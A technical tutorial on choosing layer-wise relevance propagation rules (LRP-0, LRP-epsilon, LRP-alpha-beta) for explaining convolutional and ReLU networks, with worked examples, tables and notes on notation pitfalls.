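# Choosing relevance-propagation rules for convolutional and rectifier networks, layer by layer

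## What a relevance-splitting rule does

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a neural network. If an image classifier labels a photograph "castle", LRP gives every pixel a number, called its relevance, which represents the part of the network's castle score that the pixel accounts for. These numbers can be drawn as colours over the photograph to make a heatmap. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) proposed the method for neural networks and for an older family of image classifiers.

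LRP divides the output score among the neurons in the layer below, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons one layer further down, and repeats this until it reaches the pixels. The user chooses the rule for dividing the shares at each layer. Different rules give different heatmaps for the same prediction, so the user needs a reason for the choice, and anyone reading a heatmap needs to know which rules produced it.

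### The layers involved

A convolution layer slides small grids of weights (filters) across an image or the output of an earlier layer. At each position, it multiplies the values under the filter by the filter's weights, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. Each filter produces a grid of results called a feature map. Every neuron in that map depends on one small patch of the layer below, and all of them share the filter's weights.

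Next, the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. A rectifier network uses this function between its weighted layers.

Pooling layers shrink the feature maps by replacing each small block of values, often two by two, with its largest value (max pooling) or its mean (average pooling).

Fully connected layers usually sit near the output. Each neuron in such a layer takes input from every neuron in the layer below. As in a convolution, the neuron computes a weighted sum plus a bias; only the pattern of connections differs.

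The last layer outputs one number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities, but LRP usually starts from the logit because a class's probability also rises when rival classes' scores fall, making it a poor measure of the evidence for that class alone. Montavon (2016), in *Tutorial*, works through the castle case with VGG-16, a standard image classifier with 16 weighted layers. The castle logit is 11.0, ahead of church at 9.5, monastery at 9.4 and street sign at 7.1. To explain "castle", LRP assigns a relevance of 11.0 to the castle output and zero to the other 999 classes. LRP can also start from a lower-scoring class, such as church, to produce a heatmap of the evidence for that class in the same photograph. This is useful when the network has made a mistake.

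One notation covers both kinds of weighted layer. Let i index the neurons of the lower layer and j those of the upper layer. The contribution of i to j is the activation of i times the weight between them:

z_ij = a_i w_ij

The upper neuron adds up its contributions and its bias to get z_j, and the ReLU turns that sum into the activation a_j = max(0, z_j).

### Shares, sums and conservation

Suppose the backward pass has reached an upper layer, and neuron j there holds relevance R_j. A rule fixes the share m_ij that j sends to each lower neuron i that feeds it. Bach and colleagues call these shares messages. They travel along the same connections as the activations, in the opposite direction. Each lower neuron then sums what it receives from all the upper neurons it feeds:

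R_i = Σ_j m_ij

In the general LRP step, the shares of relevance that neuron j sends out must add up to the relevance it held.

Σ_i m_ij = R_j

If every upper neuron meets this condition, the lower layer has the same total relevance as the upper layer, because both totals sum the same messages in a different order. Repeating the argument layer by layer shows that the pixel relevances add up to the logit, a property called conservation. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, compare it with Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, where the current into a junction equals the current out. Conservation lets us add up the relevance of a region's pixels and read the total as a share of the logit. If the pixels of a tower have a total relevance of 5.5 and the logit is 11.0, the tower accounts for half the score under the rules in use.

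Conservation is usually only approximate. Samek, Arras and colleagues give two reasons in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*. First, biases are part of the weighted sum, so they receive a share of the relevance that never reaches a pixel. If a bias supplies a quarter of z_j and the rule splits relevance in proportion to contributions, the bias absorbs a quarter of R_j. One can redistribute this share among the lower neurons, but it then doesn't reflect anything those neurons contributed. Second, certain rules deliberately discard some relevance to produce a cleaner heatmap.

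### Why there is a choice at all

Conservation fixes the sum of the shares but not the individual shares. Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints, the two equations above, and noted that different algorithms can satisfy them and give different results.

They also showed that some of those algorithms are useless, using a linear classifier as an example. Suppose two inputs contribute 5 and −3, with no bias, so the score is 2. One formula splits the score in proportion to the absolute size of the contributions, which gives the inputs 1.25 and 0.75. These shares add up to 2, so conservation holds, but the second input gets a positive share, as if it were evidence for the class, even though it lowered the score. Under this formula, every input gets the sign of the final score, whether it raised or lowered that score. Another formula gives each input its own contribution, 5 and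 −3. These also add up to 2, and their signs show which input raised the score and which lowered it.

So passing the conservation check is weak evidence that a heatmap is right. Bach and colleagues mention a further constraint that narrows the choice of rules a little. When a neuron's relevance and its summed contributions are both positive, and one input's positive contribution is larger than another's, the first input should receive at least as large a share of the relevance. All the rules they propose for neural networks satisfy this constraint, but it does not determine how large the shares should be or how to treat negative contributions.

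For a linear classifier, the second formula is hard to dispute. A deep network has no equally obvious answer, because a split that looks reasonable at one layer affects the splits at all the layers beneath it. Montavon, Binder, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, therefore choose the rule separately for each layer.

### Why the ReLU needs no rule

A ReLU has one input and one output, so there is nothing to split, and conservation requires relevance to pass through unchanged. Montavon's code for VGG-16 does this with a single line that copies the relevance from the ReLU's output to its input, and *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (2024) treats the ReLU in the same way.

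More generally, Bach and colleagues state that once a neuron's relevance R_j is fixed, the way it divides among the inputs does not depend on the neuron's activation function, which can be a ReLU, a hyperbolic tangent or a function with no derivative. The gradient differs because the chain rule multiplies it by the derivative of the activation function at every layer.

The ReLU still affects the heatmap through R_j, because it determines the activation a_j and therefore how much neuron j contributes to the layer above. A neuron with a negative weighted sum outputs zero and contributes nothing to that layer, so any rule that splits relevance by contribution gives it none, and it has none to pass to the layer below.

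A rule for "ReLU layers" or "rectifier layers", as papers often call them, applies to the convolution or fully connected layer whose weighted sum goes into the ReLU. In the interior of the network, the inputs to that layer come from the ReLU below and are never negative, so the sign of a contribution is the sign of the weight. Several of the standard rules rely on this. Pixel values can be negative after the usual normalisation, which is one reason the first layer has its own rules.

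### The computation in four steps

Computing every share m_ij one at a time would be slow, since VGG-16 has about 138 million weights and a convolution reuses each of its weights at many positions. Most rules avoid this because they fit one template. Montavon writes it with a function ρ, which may alter the weights, and a small amount ε, which may increase the denominator:

R_i = Σ_j [ a_i ρ(w_ij) / (ε + Σ_k a_k ρ(w_kj)) ] R_j

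Here k runs over the bias and all the lower neurons that feed j. The choice of ρ and ε determines the rule. If ρ leaves the weights unchanged and ε is zero, the template gives the pure rule, which splits relevance in proportion to contributions.

1. Forward pass: compute z_j = ε + Σ_k a_k ρ(w_kj) for every upper neuron.
2. Division: compute s_j = R_j / z_j.
3. Backward pass: compute c_i = Σ_j ρ(w_ij) s_j for every lower neuron.
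4. Multiplication by the activation: R_i = a_i c_i.

Substituting each step into the next gives back the template. The bias enters in step 1 but has no counterpart in step 4, where its share drops out of the total.

Step 1 is an ordinary forward pass through the layer with modified weights, and steps 2 and 4 are element-by-element arithmetic. Any deep learning library can compute step 3 as a gradient, without special code for convolutions. The derivative of z_j with respect to a_i is ρ(w_ij), so c_i equals the gradient of Σ_j z_j s_j with respect to a_i, provided that the program holds s_j constant. Montavon's code adds a billionth to each denominator to keep the division defined when a neuron's weighted sum is zero. Some rules need extra passes. His first-layer rule, for instance, runs the same four steps with two additional copies of the weights.

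LRP is fast. In their review, Samek and colleagues measured 204 LRP explanations per second for VGG-16 on a graphics processor, compared with 5.8 for integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path of images, and 2.4 for a method that covers up one patch of the image after another. They estimated that LRP takes roughly as much computation as three forward passes. Someone unsure between two rules can therefore run both on a whole test set.

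### From signed relevance to a red and blue picture

At the input layer, each pixel has three relevance values, one for each colour channel. Montavon adds the three, which leaves the total relevance unchanged, and draws positive sums in red and negative sums in blue. Red marks pixels that raised the score of the class being explained, and blue marks pixels that lowered it. In the castle photograph, the castle's outline is red, while a traffic sign and a roof at the left edge are blue.

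Red can also fall on places where nothing is drawn. In Montavon's tutorial, a small network's heatmap for a handwritten "3" shows two red bars on the blank background beside the digit. Ink there would make the 3 look more like an 8, so the blank space is evidence for a 3.

Some of what a reader sees in such a picture comes from how it is drawn, not from the propagation rule. Adding the channels is one of many ways to merge them. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), a benchmark built on synthetic scenes in which the relevant objects are known, tried ten because the literature had not agreed on one. The colour scale also affects the picture. In one experiment, Bach and colleagues divided the map by its largest absolute value before colouring it, which makes the pattern easy to see but makes weak and strong predictions look equally vivid. They also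 used a colour map in which zero is green, so the legend is worth checking before interpreting a colour.

If a rule passes relevance only to positive contributions and starts from a positive logit, its heatmap cannot contain any blue, even if parts of the input counted strongly against the class. A heatmap without blue therefore can't be taken as evidence that nothing counted against the class.

### The example neuron

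Applying every rule to the same small example makes the comparison fairer. The neuron below has three inputs and no bias.

| Input | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.3 | −3 | −3.9 |
| Sum | | | 0.1 |

The weighted sum is 0.1, which the ReLU leaves unchanged because it is positive. The backward pass has assigned this neuron a relevance of 1, so the shares it passes to its inputs can be read as fractions of the whole. A neuron's relevance can be larger than its activation. For example, if this neuron were the only input to a logit, with a weight of 10, the logit would be 1 and the neuron would receive all of it as relevance.

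The first two inputs add 4 to the sum and the third subtracts 3.9, so the output is 0.1, a fortieth of the positive contributions. Conservation requires the three shares to add up to 1, but it does not determine whether the third input, which cancelled nearly everything the other two contributed, should get a large negative share, a small one or none.

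## Fully connected layers: the pure rule and the stabilised rule

The backward pass starts at the output, and in many image classifiers the first layers it reaches are fully connected. The simplest rule for them is the pure rule, LRP-0, which some papers call LRP-z. It splits a neuron's relevance in proportion to the contributions:

m_ij = (z_ij / z_j) R_j

For the example neuron, z_j is 0.1 and R_j is 1, so the rule multiplies every contribution by ten. The contributions 3, 1 and −3.9 become shares of 30, 10 and −39. These add up to 1, so conservation holds, but each share is far larger in magnitude than the relevance being divided, and the largest, for the third input, is negative.

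The stabilised rule, LRP-ε, moves the denominator away from zero by a positive constant ε:

m_ij = z_ij / (z_j + ε sign(z_j)) × R_j

Here sign(z_j) is 1 if z_j ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise. With ε = 0.1, the example neuron's denominator doubles to 0.2 and the shares halve to 15, 5 and −19.5, which add up to 0.5. The other half of the relevance reaches no input and is usually described as absorbed by ε.

### Near-cancellation

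Under the pure rule, the absolute shares add up to Σ_i |z_ij| / |z_j| times the neuron's relevance. For the example neuron, that factor is 7.9 / 0.1 = 79. If the third activation were 0.5 instead of 1.3, its contribution would be −1.5, the sum would be 2.5, and the shares would be 1.2, 0.4 and −0.6, giving a factor of 2.2. The weights are the same in both cases, but the negative contribution cancels less of the positive contribution in the second.

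Bach and colleagues introduced ε because, for a fixed R_j, the pure rule's shares grow without limit as z_j approaches zero. In a real backward pass, however, a barely active neuron also has a small R_j, because it contributes little to the layer above. A result about the pure rule in ReLU networks shows how far the small R_j offsets the growth in the shares.

### Why the pure rule equals gradient × input

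Gradient × input is a simpler attribution method that multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to that input. In a ReLU network, the pure rule gives exactly the same numbers if every layer uses it and each denominator z_j includes the bias. We write f for the logit and g_j for its derivative with respect to the activation a_j.

1. The logit is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations plus a bias, and its relevance is f. The pure rule gives hidden neuron j the share (a_j w_j / f) × f = a_j w_j. The derivative of f with respect to a_j is w_j, so R_j = a_j g_j.
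2. Suppose R_j = a_j g_j holds for every neuron in some upper layer. The message from j to i is then m_ij = (a_i w_ij / z_j) × a_j g_j.
3. If j is active, the ReLU has left its sum unchanged, so a_j = z_j. The two cancel, leaving m_ij = a_i w_ij g_j. If j is inactive, a_j is zero and so is the message.
4. Adding up the messages gives R_i = a_i Σ_j w_ij g_j, where the sum runs over the active neurons only.
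5. By the chain rule, g_i is the sum over all j of w_ij g_j times the derivative of the ReLU at z_j. That derivative is 1 for active neurons and 0 for inactive ones, so g_i equals the sum in step 4. Hence R_i = a_i g_i, which is the assumption of step 2 one layer further down.

Repeating steps 2 to 5 down to the pixels gives each pixel a relevance equal to its value times the derivative of the logit with respect to that pixel. This still holds with max pooling if all the relevance goes to the largest input, because the gradient also goes only to that input.

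We can check this with the example neuron, again as the only input to a logit of 1, with a weight of 10. The derivative of the logit with respect to the neuron's first input is 10 × 2 = 20. Multiplying by that input's activation of 1.5 gives 30, the same share as under the pure rule.

Ancona and colleagues (2018) generalise the result in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*. For any activation function, the rule amounts to a backward pass that replaces the chain rule's derivative with the ratio a_j / z_j. For an active ReLU, both are 1. For a hyperbolic tangent at z_j = 2, the ratio is 0.48 and the derivative is 0.07, so the two methods give different results in networks with saturating neurons.

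Step 3 also shows that dividing by a small number is mostly harmless here, because the message a_i w_ij g_j has no denominator. If the third activation rises from 1.3 to 1.32, the neuron's sum falls to 0.04 and the logit to 0.4, but the shares barely move, to 30, 10 and −39.6. They are large only relative to the score they are meant to explain. At 1.34 the sum is negative, so the ReLU outputs zero and all three shares drop to zero at once, a jump that matters more than the division.

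Running the pure rule through a whole ReLU network gives the same result as gradient × input, which needs only one ordinary gradient computation. The rule is still useful for testing LRP code, because any difference from gradient × input beyond rounding error means that there is a bug or that biases are handled differently. The equality also means that an input of zero always gets zero relevance, even if that zero matters to the network's output. In their main experiments on handwritten digits, Bach and colleagues coded white pixels as −1 and black ones as 1, so blank areas could receive relevance. If they had coded white as 0, those areas of their heatmaps would have been empty.

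### Biases in the denominator

If the example neuron has a bias of 0.4 and its relevance stays at 1, z_j is 0.5 and the pure rule returns 6, 2 and −7.8. These shares add up to 0.2, and the remaining 0.8 goes to the bias. In general, the inputs receive R_j (1 − b_j / z_j) in total, where b_j is the bias. A negative bias has the opposite effect. With b_j = −0.05, the shares are 60, 20 and −78, which add up to 2, twice the neuron's relevance. Over a whole ReLU network, the pixel relevances add up to the logit minus the sum of each bias times the logit's derivative with respect to that bias.

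One can instead divide by the sum of the inputs' contributions, without the bias. Conservation then holds exactly, but the equality with gradient × input fails because every message gains an extra factor of z_j / (z_j − b_j). With the bias of 0.4, that factor is 5, and the shares return to 30, 10 and −39 even though the bias supplied four fifths of the activation.

Dividing by z_j − b_j can badly distort the shares. An active ReLU neuron always has a positive z_j, but z_j − b_j can be negative or arbitrarily close to zero. If the bias is 0.5 and the third activation is 1.4, the inputs sum to −0.2 and only the bias keeps the neuron active, at 0.3. Dividing by −0.2 gives shares of −15, −5 and 21. These add up to 1, but every sign is wrong, because the two inputs that pushed the neuron up get negative shares and the one that pushed it down gets a positive share. If the relevance sum matches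 the logit perfectly in a network with large biases, the code may be using this variant, so its treatment of biases is worth checking.

### What ε does to each message

For an active ReLU neuron, z_j equals the activation a. The stabilised message is therefore the pure message times

a / (a + ε)

The table shows this factor for ε = 0.1.

| Activation of the upper neuron | Fraction of each message kept |
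|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 50% |
| 1 | 91% |
| 10 | 99% |

So ε shrinks the messages from weakly active neurons most and barely changes those from strongly active ones. It scales all of a neuron's messages by the same factor, so their proportions don't change. The example neuron's shares are in the ratio 30 : 10 : −39 for any ε. ε can clean up a heatmap only by changing how much each upper neuron counts, because it doesn't affect the cancellation inside a neuron.

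The factors multiply along every path from the logit to a pixel. If every neuron's activation were ten times ε, each layer would keep 91% of the relevance and 16 layers would keep about 22%, even without biases. An ε that looks negligible at one layer can therefore remove most of the relevance in a deep network.

The total relevance does not always fall, however. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 1 and a relevance of 5, and another has an activation of 0.1 and a relevance of −3, for a total relevance of 2. With ε = 0.1, they pass on about 4.5 and −1.5, for a total of about 3. The total rises because ε absorbs more negative relevance than positive.

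Bach and colleagues use an imbalance of this kind to explain a pattern in their heatmaps. They compared ε = 0.01 with ε = 100 on photographs, using a pretrained 1,000-class network from the Caffe software package. The small value gave the finest-grained heatmaps with the most negative relevance, and the large value gave coarser, more positive ones. They assume that neurons with small weighted sums produce much of the negative relevance. A small sum can sometimes mean that positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, and such a neuron can turn much of its relevance into negative messages. Strongly active neurons tend to hold positive relevance when the logit is positive. They call this argument qualitative and say they checked it on only a small number of images, so it may not hold for a different architecture.

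### Speckle in deep networks

While the same neurons stay active, a ReLU network is a linear function of its input and its gradient is constant. When a neuron switches on or off, the gradient jumps, as it did for the example neuron between 1.32 and 1.34. A deep network has many neurons that can switch, and a switch in one layer changes the sums in every layer above it.

*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) shows that the gradients of standard feedforward networks increasingly resemble white noise as the networks get deeper, so the gradient at one input is a poor predictor of the gradient at a similar input. This gradient shattering is separate from the problem of vanishing or exploding gradients, which concerns their size. It is much less severe in networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

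Shattering describes how the gradient varies from one image to the next, while speckle is a pattern across the pixels of one image. The two are connected because a pixel's gradient sums over a huge number of paths through the network, with weights of both signs, and neighbouring pixels reach the logit through slightly different sets of active neurons, so their gradients need not agree. Multiplying by the pixel values doesn't remove this noise, since neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. The heatmap therefore shows red and blue dots side by side on a single surface.

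Samek and colleagues conclude that methods relying on gradients will systematically give noisy explanations of deep models. They add that, in a ReLU network without biases, gradient × input amounts to comparing the image with a reference image very close to zero. This reference is usually far from the actual image, which they say causes spurious negative relevance. They also list freedom from gradient shattering among the advantages of propagation methods such as LRP. The pure rule applied throughout a ReLU network can't have this advantage, because its output is gradient × input, so any advantage must come from using other rules at some layers.

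The stabilised rule helps a little. A neuron about to switch off has an activation near zero, so a / (a + ε) is also near zero, and its messages shrink towards zero before the switch. Suppose the example neuron feeds its logit with a weight of 10, and ε = 0.1 is applied at that neuron only. As the third activation rises through 1.3, 1.32, 1.33 and 1.34, the first input's share falls from 15 to 8.6, 2.7 and 0. Under the pure rule, it stays at 30 for the first three values and then drops to 0. But the messages of strongly active neurons barely change and still have mixed signs, so with a small ε the map is nearly gradient × input, including the speckle. A large ε gives a smoother map, but fewer neurons contribute to it.

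### Signed evidence in shallow networks

Networks with few layers have little shattering, so the pure rule can work well on them. Bach and colleagues used it on fully connected networks with three hidden layers of 1,296 units, trained on handwritten digits. When they explained the class "4" for a handwritten 4, the gap at the top of the digit received strong positive relevance. When they explained "9" for the same image, the gap received negative relevance, because a 9 would have a stroke there to close the loop. For a handwritten 3, the middle stroke counted in favour of both "3" and "8", while the missing strokes on the left counted for "3" and against "8".

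These patterns appeared with both ReLUs and hyperbolic tangents, and in networks trained for 10,000 steps (about 97% accuracy) and for a million (99.2%), although the briefly trained ReLU network spread its relevance over larger areas. Negative relevance also helped identify pixels that could be inverted to change the classification. When the researchers computed the heatmap for "8" on images of a 3 and inverted the most negative pixels, the network eventually began to classify the images as 8s. The same method worked less well on 4s with "9" as the target. The score for "9" rose moderately, but the result looked like a noisy blob on a stick rather than a clear 9.

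### Why these rules suit the layers near the output

The top few layers of a deep network form a shallow network of their own. They take features computed by the layers below and weigh them for and against each class. An invented example shows why the signs of these contributions matter. Suppose the last hidden layer has a neuron for stone walls with activation 2, one for battlements with activation 1 and one for a steeple with activation 0.5.

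| Feature | Contribution to "castle" | Contribution to "church" |
|---|---|---|
| Stone walls | 6 | 6 |
| Battlements | 4 | −2 |
| Steeple | −1 | 2 |
| Logit | 9 | 6 |

At this layer the pure rule returns exactly the contributions in the table. The output is a linear classifier of its inputs, and this split is hardest to dispute for linear classifiers. Stone walls contribute the most to both classes but don't help distinguish them. The battlements and the steeple do help, and two of their four contributions are negative. A rule that passed relevance only to positive contributions would drop those two and make the heatmaps for "castle" and "church" look more alike, with most of the relevance on the walls in both.

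The pure rule also makes it easy to explain the difference between two logits. Subtracting the church column from the castle column gives 0, 6 and −3, which add up to 3, the difference between the logits. The walls get 0 because they contribute equally to both. If the pure rule is used in every layer, with biases in the denominators, the same subtraction works pixel by pixel, because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients.

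The argument for LRP-0 or LRP-ε is strong at the output layer and weakens with each layer below it, as gradient shattering sets in and more of the negative relevance is noise. The layer at which to stop using these rules has to be found by experiment.

### Choosing ε

ε can be used to prevent division by zero or to reduce noise, and the two uses need very different values. About a billionth is enough to prevent division by zero. In a 16-layer network whose active neurons have activations around 1, so little relevance is lost with this value that the map looks the same as the pure rule's. To reduce noise, ε has to be comparable to the activations of the neurons one wants to suppress.

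A fixed ε is risky for denoising because the scale of a ReLU layer is partly arbitrary. Multiplying all the weights and biases of one hidden layer by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the network's function and its gradients unchanged, but it changes the heatmap. A neuron in the first of these layers that had an activation of 0.1 now has an activation of 1, and with ε = 0.1 its messages keep 91% of their size instead of 50%.

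Setting ε to a fraction of the layer's typical activation removes this dependence. Montavon's tutorial does this in the middle layers of VGG-16, where ε is a quarter of the root mean square of the layer's weighted sums. If a neuron's weighted sum equals that root mean square, its messages shrink to 80% of their size without ε. If the sum is a tenth as large, they shrink to 29%. However, ε then varies from image to image, which makes the amount of relevance absorbed harder to compare across a test set.

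Bach and colleagues left the stabiliser out of their digit experiments because it makes relevance leak, particularly when explaining a class other than the digit shown. The output layer passes back only a fraction |f| / (|f| + ε) of the relevance, where f is the logit of the class being explained, and a class the network does not predict can easily have a logit near zero. With f = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, half the relevance is lost at the output layer.

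### A recent case: one ε for a whole network

In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) used ε = 0.1 at every layer of a small network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that meteorologists use as a standard example of chaos. The network takes the current values of the three variables and predicts their values a quarter of a time unit later. It has three fully connected hidden ReLU layers of 128, 64 and 64 neurons, and its forecasts are nearly perfect on held-out data (R² = 0.9999).

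Higgs and colleagues call their ε of 0.1 relatively large and say that it damps propagation through neurons with small weighted sums. Even so, the signed relevances had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient × input, over 500 states and all nine pairs of input and output variables. With the signs removed, the correlation was 0.90. Since the network uses only ReLUs, the pure rule with biases in the denominators would have given exactly 1, so the shortfall is a fair measure of ε's effect. Passing only positive contributions at the penultimate layer, while keeping ε = 0.1 elsewhere, had a much larger effect and lowered the signed correlation to 0.68. Higgs and colleagues warn that favouring positive contributions can distort explanations of weather and climate models, where the outcome depends on a balance between opposing processes.

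Because the true equations are known, they could also compare the relevances with physics. They multiplied the derivatives of the real system by its state to get a physical counterpart of gradient × input, and found that the methods built the same way matched its signs in at least 90% of the cases they scored. But for six of the seven attribution methods they tested, agreement with the matching physical reference was poorest in the stable regions, where the forecasts were best. They interpret this to mean that a network can forecast well there without having learned the right dependencies. An odd-looking relevance map may then correctly show what the network learned, and changing ε would be the wrong response.

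The study also shows why the sign in the LRP-ε formula matters. Higgs and colleagues print a version that adds ε without matching the sign of z_j. This makes no difference in the hidden layers of a ReLU network, because neurons with negative sums have no relevance to pass on. It matters at the output because the study used standardised data, in which a forecast slightly below average is a small negative number. With ε = 0.1, an output of −0.1 gives a denominator of zero, and an output of −0.15 gives −0.05, which triples the relevance instead of damping it.

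The case is weak evidence about deep image classifiers, since little shattering can occur in a network with three inputs and three hidden layers. It is better evidence about small regression networks, where using LRP-ε in every layer looks like a reasonable default.

### Recognising a bad choice

If ε is too small for the depth of the network, the heatmap is speckled, with red and blue pixels alternating on uniform surfaces. The relevance sum can't be used to detect this, because it matches the logit apart from the biases. A better check is to divide the sum of the absolute relevances by the absolute value of the relevance sum. This ratio is 79 for the example neuron. A high ratio over a whole image means that the score is a small difference between large positive and negative relevances, so the total for any one region could change greatly if its border moved by a few pixels.

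If ε is too large, the heatmap is coarse and mostly red, with a few blobs in the receptive fields of the most active neurons. The relevance sum is usually well below the logit, but it can be above it if ε has absorbed mainly negative relevance. If the software rescales the map before colouring it, the loss won't be visible in the heatmap. Printing the relevance sum after each layer shows where the loss occurs. A steady decline from layer to layer suggests a fixed ε that is too large everywhere, and a sudden drop at one layer suggests that its activations are on a smaller scale than the rest. Biases also change the sum, but a second run with ε close to zero isolates the effect of ε, which is the difference between the two totals.

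## Convolution layers with rectifiers: separating positive and negative contributions

Below the fully connected layers, the backward pass goes through a long stack of convolution layers, each followed by a ReLU, where the pure rule and LRP-ε with a small ε give speckled heatmaps. LRP-αβ, another rule from Bach and colleagues, avoids dividing by a sum in which positive and negative contributions have partly cancelled. It collects a neuron's positive contributions in one pool and its negative contributions in another, and splits relevance within each pool:

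m_ij = ( α z_ij⁺ / Σ_k z_kj⁺ − β z_ij⁻ / Σ_k z_kj⁻ ) R_j

Here z_ij⁺ equals the contribution when it is positive and is zero otherwise, and z_ij⁻ equals the size of the contribution when it is negative and is zero otherwise. The user picks α and β so that β ≥ 0 and α − β = 1, which makes the shares add up to R_j. The usual settings are α = 1, β = 0, which is the positive-only rule (LRP-z+), and α = 2, β = 1.

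The example neuron has 4 in its positive pool and 3.9 in its negative pool.

| Input | Contribution | LRP-0 | α = 1, β = 0 | α = 2, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 30 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −3.9 | −39 | 0 | −1 |

The absolute shares add up to α + β times the neuron's relevance. This factor is 1 or 3 here, compared with 79 under the pure rule. In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) show that the pure rule fits the same formula if α and β can differ from neuron to neuron. For the example neuron, α would be 40 and β 39. LRP-αβ uses the same two values for every neuron, so near-cancellation can't inflate the shares.

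The drawback is that the total negative share doesn't reflect how strong the negative contributions are. If the third activation falls from 1.3 to 0.5, the third input opposes the other two much less, and its share under the pure rule shrinks from −39 to −0.6. With α = 2 and β = 1, its share stays at −1, and it would still be −1 if the contribution were only −0.001. So the position of the blue regions in such a heatmap gives some information about the network, but the total amount of blue depends heavily on β.

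The formula also breaks down at a neuron with no negative contributions, because the β term becomes 0/0. Software usually drops that term, so the neuron passes on α times its relevance. In a small network that Gibaru and Nyiri work through, a neuron with relevance 12 therefore passes on 24, and the inputs receive a total relevance of 18 for an output of 6. They fix this by splitting all of the neuron's relevance among the contributions of whichever sign is present. The problem should be rare in the middle of a large network, where a 3 × 3 filter over 512 feature maps has 4,608 inputs, and more common in small or very sparse networks.

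Biases matter less than under the pure rule. A bias is added to the pool that matches its sign, so a bias of 0.4 raises the example neuron's positive pool to 4.4 and takes 9% of the relevance under the positive-only rule, compared with 80% under the pure rule. Some code leaves the bias out, including the sample code that *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) provides. Leaving it out was risky under the pure rule because the remaining sum could change sign, but a sum of positive contributions stays positive.

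Gibaru and Nyiri measured these effects on VGG-16, using one rule for all the weighted layers and their remedy for empty pools. The first two numeric columns are averages over 200 photographs. The last is the median change in the heatmap when they added noise too faint to see to each of 40 photographs.

| Rule | Share of the logit absorbed by biases | Negative share of the pixel relevance | Change under faint noise |
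|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 92% | 50% | 1.5% |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 16% | 0% | 0.06% |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 32% | 20% | 0.07% |

### Three notations for one rule

Papers write the constraint on α and β in different ways, and the same pair of numbers can mean different things.

| Constraint | Positive-only rule | Setting with negative relevance |
|---|---|---|
| α − β = 1 | α = 1, β = 0 | α = 2, β = 1 |
| α + β = 1 | α = 1, β = 0 | α = 2, β = −1 |
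| β alone, with α = 1 + β | β = 0 | β = 1 |

The form α + β = 1 appears in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025), and Gibaru and Nyiri's paper. Here the minus sign is part of β rather than the formula. The one-parameter form is called "LRP-β" or the "β-rule".

The first two conventions are easy to mix up, and the effect is large. Entering β = −1 in software that expects α − β = 1, or β = 1 in software that expects α + β = 1, produces shares of 1.5, 0.5 and +1 for the example neuron. The relevance triples at every layer, and the input with a negative contribution receives positive relevance. Running the example neuron through the software takes a minute and shows which convention it uses.

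### How the heatmaps differ

With α = 1 and β = 0, the heatmap for a positive logit contains no negative (blue) relevance. The map is smooth because neighbouring pixels feed mostly the same neurons and no relevance messages cancel. For the same reasons, it tends to spread over a whole object and some of its surroundings.

With α = 2 and β = 1, blue regions appear and the red ones become more concentrated. In a single layer, let p be the relevance an input receives from all the positive pools it belongs to when α = 1, and n the amount the negative pools take from it when β = 1. The positive-only rule gives the input p, while α = 2 and β = 1 give it 2p − n. Its relevance therefore rises if n is less than p, falls if n is greater than p, and turns negative if n is more than 2p. Relevance shifts from inputs that support some neurons and oppose others to inputs that mostly support them. Montavon,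 Samek and Müller call this a sparsifying effect.

*Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2019) explains a network that uses brain scans to separate patients with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. An area with features that the network associates with healthy brains can lower the Alzheimer's score. With β above zero, this also reduces the relevance of nearby tissue that raised the score, because both fall within the receptive fields of the same neurons. The study mainly used β = 0 so that the maps would show only evidence for the disease. It repeated the analysis with β at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 to see whether the findings held, which is a sensible check whenever a conclusion depends on which regions appear red in the map.

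In 2016, Samek, Montavon and colleagues wrote in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* that α = 2, β = 1 works well for a wide range of networks. A year later, Montavon, Samek and Müller reported that this setting works well on CaffeNet, which has eight weighted layers, but that the positive-only rule (α = 1, β = 0) is more stable on GoogLeNet, which has 22. They recommended the positive-only rule as the default for hidden layers, and α = 2, β = 1 if the user needs negative relevance or finds the heatmaps too diffuse.

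Amplification could explain the difference between the two networks. With α = 2 and β = 1, the sum of the absolute relevances can triple at each layer, so it could grow by a factor of about 6,600 over eight layers and about 31 billion over 22. Actual growth is far smaller because positive and negative messages cancel. The 20% negative share in the table suggests that growth is modest on VGG-16. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network that does not use ReLUs, Gibaru and Nyiri found that the absolute relevances added up to 21 times the logit in the median image. Growth therefore depends on the architecture, and anyone using β > 0 in a deep network should compute the ratio of summed absolute relevances to the logit before trusting the map.

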